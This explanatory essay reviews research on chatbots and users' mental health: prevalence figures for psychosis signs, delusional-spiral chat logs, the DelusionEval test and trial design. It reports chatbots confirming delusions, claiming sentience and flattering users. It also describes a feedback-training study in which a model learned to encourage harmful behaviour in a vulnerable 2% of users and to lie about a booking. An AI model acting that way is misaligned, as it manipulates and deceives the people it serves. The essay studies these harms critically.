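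*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale was "reality distortion potential", which is severe when the AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. Another was the user's vulnerability, which is severe in an acute crisis, for example. The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or ending a relationship because of the belief.

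| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| The same signs (OpenAI) | Messages | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Severe vulnerability (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | about 0.3% |
| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | 0.076% |
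| Signs that a distorted belief took hold (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | 0.048% |

The match between 0.07% and 0.076% is a coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI's weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly figure would be 0.07% if the same users showed these signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different users each week.

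Detection errors matter a great deal when counting something this rare. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and 43% of those would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detection to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if highly accurate.

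The checks by Sharma and colleagues don't rule out that many of their own "severe" ratings are mistakes. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that includes any "moderate" conversation the model wrongly rated "severe". If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 "severe", those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% of conversations with that rating.

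Detectors miss cases too. The first filter in the Anthropic study missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, not a user's whole history. In a separate post on recognising context, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary conversations.

Even perfect detection would measure how often signs of mental health problems appear, not how often the AI causes harm. Psychotic disorders affect several adults in every thousand in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many with psychotic symptoms even if it never affects anyone's mental health. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and it may help them.

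The 0.048% figure comes closest to measuring an effect, because it counts only cases where the user showed some sign of accepting the distortion. Sharma and colleagues consider it a likely lower bound, because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to report it. But it could also overstate the AI's influence. Users most often sought validation and built on it, and someone who tells Claude that the pieces are falling into place may have been nearly convinced already.

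### Chat logs from people who came to harm

In a "delusional spiral", a user and a chatbot build on a false belief together over many exchanges. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some came through a survey and others through a support organisation, and several had appeared in news stories. One had died by suicide. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

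The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. The median conversation had 14 messages, no longer than those in persuasion experiments, though some were extremely long. Unlike participants in those experiments, these users came back repeatedly, averaging about 250 conversations each.

A language model labelled every message using 28 categories. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. It also found that the chatbots claimed or hinted that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The labels are only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57 against the human majority, and the humans scored 0.61 against each other. Two researchers checked the 133 messages that the model had labelled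 as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

These percentages don't measure how common spirals are, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may tell those users just as often that their ideas are historic.

Some patterns in the logs suggest that the chatbots made things worse. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. When either side did so, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. But Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, and a user who is falling in love with a chatbot would probably keep writing regardless of how it replied.

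Psychiatric records are another source. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and others, who reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These notes include a clinician's assessment, which the chat logs lack, but they cover only people who reached psychiatric care.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses the chat logs to test newer models. It gives current chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and checks the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to such spirals. The chatbots still show these behaviours. Because every model receives the same histories, any difference between their replies beyond chance comes from the models, not the users. The test can't show how a user would have reacted to a different reply, and its failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations because the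 histories are far from typical.

### Training that singles out a vulnerable minority

The rare large effects discussed so far come from differences between people, but they could also arise because a chatbot treats a few people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first demonstration that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

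The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave Llama's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more of the answers that got a thumbs up, collected new feedback and repeated the process.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Background information suggested that users in this minority were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting also emerged without hints of gullibility, when the background information differed in other ways.

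One would expect this from the training, because a model earns the most approval by telling the two groups of users apart, encouraging the 2% who approve of encouragement and giving sensible advice to the other 98%.

The result barely shows up in averages. If the 2% moved 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 1 point. A test without users from the targeted group would find no effect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. An experiment on paid volunteers could also miss the behaviour, however large the sample, if none of them gave the cues that trigger it.

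Two attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding standard safety data to the training set, even when it made up 75% of the examples, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another, where the chatbot had learned to lie about having made a booking, it learned to talk users out of booking instead when trained on the filtered data.

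The users in these experiments were simulated. Real susceptible users might be harder to identify, or might not reward harmful answers as consistently. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation only needs to be realistic for a small share of people.

Later evidence from real users supports one part of the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. A model that Anthropic trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more of this potential. Developers who train on such approval could therefore reward harmful answers by accident.

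In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause might be newer models, or a change in who leaves feedback or how much people trust AI. Neither result shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users. Researchers could test this directly by sending a chatbot the same request with different background information about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with their trained model.

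### Were these users already ill or already convinced?

The people in these studies might have developed the same delusions without a chatbot. Illness can also cause heavy use, since someone in a manic episode may write to a chatbot all night. The logs would then contain thousands of messages followed by a crisis, even if the messages did not contribute to the crisis.

The objection combines the claim that these users were already ill with the claim that they would have formed the same beliefs anyway. Only the second would mean that the chatbot had no effect. If someone with a history of psychosis would have rated a persecution theory at 60 without the chatbot but rates it at 95 with it, the individual treatment effect is still 35 points. It is zero only if they would have reached 95 anyway. Previous illness might even make an effect more likely. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of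 an actual distortion were more common when users were more vulnerable and when they treated the AI as an authority, which is an extreme form of the trust that predicts persuasion in experiments. These findings are also correlations, so the same objection applies to them.

Case histories can help a little. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues first used a chatbot to write fiction and later came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This belief could hardly have taken that form without a chatbot, although the person might have developed a different delusion.

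A better approach would compare people who develop delusions with equally heavy users who don't, using medical records from before either group started using a chatbot. This would show whether the affected users were already ill, but the groups could still differ in unrecorded ways. Researchers could also compare each person's symptoms before and after they began heavy use. That would rule out stable differences between people as an explanation, but a new episode of illness could still have caused the heavy use.

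Random assignment would deal with both problems. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, shows why a baseline measurement alone is not enough. Participants became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots during the study, and without a control group this change could have been attributed to personalisation. But participants whose chatbot used memory to personalise its answers ended up less accepting of seeking advice and care than the control group, after adjusting for initial views.

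Assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical, but a company could randomise the order in which users receive a safer version. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That figure doesn't measure whether users did better as a result. If a random half of users had received the update a month before the rest, previous illness would have been equally common in both halves, so any difference in later symptoms beyond chance would have been an effect of the update.

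Such a trial would be too big for most academic teams but easy for a large AI company. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a safer chatbot would halve that. The trial would need about 134,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 43% of the flagged users were false alarms, as in the earlier example, the flagged share would fall only from 0.07% to 0.05%, and the trial would need about 470,000 users. The company would also need a measure of symptoms that doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies, such as a short questionnaire, since a safer chatbot might lead users to mention their delusions less often without reducing the delusions themselves.
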